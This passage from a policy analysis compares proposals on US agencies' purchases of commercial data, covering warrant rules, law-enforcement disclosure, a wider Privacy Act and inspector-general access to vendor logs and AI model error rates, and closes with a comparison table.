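The case for requiring court approval is good when an analyst wants to look up a particular American, but weaker when an agency buys a mixed foreign dataset. The House's 2024 bill applies the rule to purchases, which is easier to enforce because a contract leaves more evidence than a search, but it risks cutting off foreign data that nobody objects to. Applying the rule to searches would avoid that problem, but it works only if the search log is complete and someone outside the agency can read it.

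### Two proposals from outside Congress

Sherman argues that ODNI's September 2026 report widened the disclosure gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, which has no matching duty to publish. He wants Congress to require law-enforcement agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

His proposal would matter most for ICE and CBP, whose purchases have mostly come to light through leaked documents, contract notices and audits. It would also help with the FBI, which is partly an intelligence agency and partly a police force. A purchase for the FBI's criminal investigators may never count towards ODNI's totals, even if its counter-intelligence staff buy the same product. Disclosure would not stop any purchase, but ATF gave up Webloc within weeks of being asked about it in public, which suggests that disclosure can still have an effect.

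In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2026) calls for rebuilding the Privacy Act of 1974 with wider coverage and independent oversight. The Act's current coverage is weak for purchased data. To cover the shipyard platform, Congress would have to drop the test of whether staff look people up by name and extend the Act to commercial databases that an agency searches remotely.

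Even then, the right to see one's own record would be of little use when the record is classified. Independent oversight would help the people in these databases more, because an overseer with a clearance could check the records for them.

### What no bill covers

None of these bills would require an agency to tell an inspector general when it signs a contract for commercial data, or to measure how often a purchased model is wrong about people. None would give inspectors general a clear right to the logs and models on a vendor's computers.

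Congress could close these gaps without settling the argument over warrants. It could amend the inspector general statutes so that records "available to" a department include those that a contractor holds for it or creates while serving it. Section 705 could require the advance report on a new AI tool to state its false-flag rate and name the data behind it. Officials could object to the extra work, and vendors to the exposure, but the concern that a warrant would slow down an investigation is not a reason to keep a signed contract from an inspector general.

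The table compares the proposals with the gaps. "No" means that the measure would leave things as they are.

| Measure | Court approval | Notice of contracts | Public reporting | Access to vendor systems | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on purchases (Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act; Government Surveillance Reform Act) | Yes, for Americans' phone, account and communications records | No | No | No | No |
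| Warrant rule for section 702 searches | For collected communications, not bought data | No | No | No | No |
| Senate intelligence bill, S. 4615 | No | Only of novel AI uses, to the committees | No | No | Security research only |
| Wyden's rejected amendment on contractors | No, but it would bar some sellers | No | No | No | No |
| Sherman's disclosure rule | No | No | Yes, for law enforcement | No | No |
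| Bloch-Wehba's wider Privacy Act | No | No | Notices for more record systems | Possibly, through an independent overseer | No |
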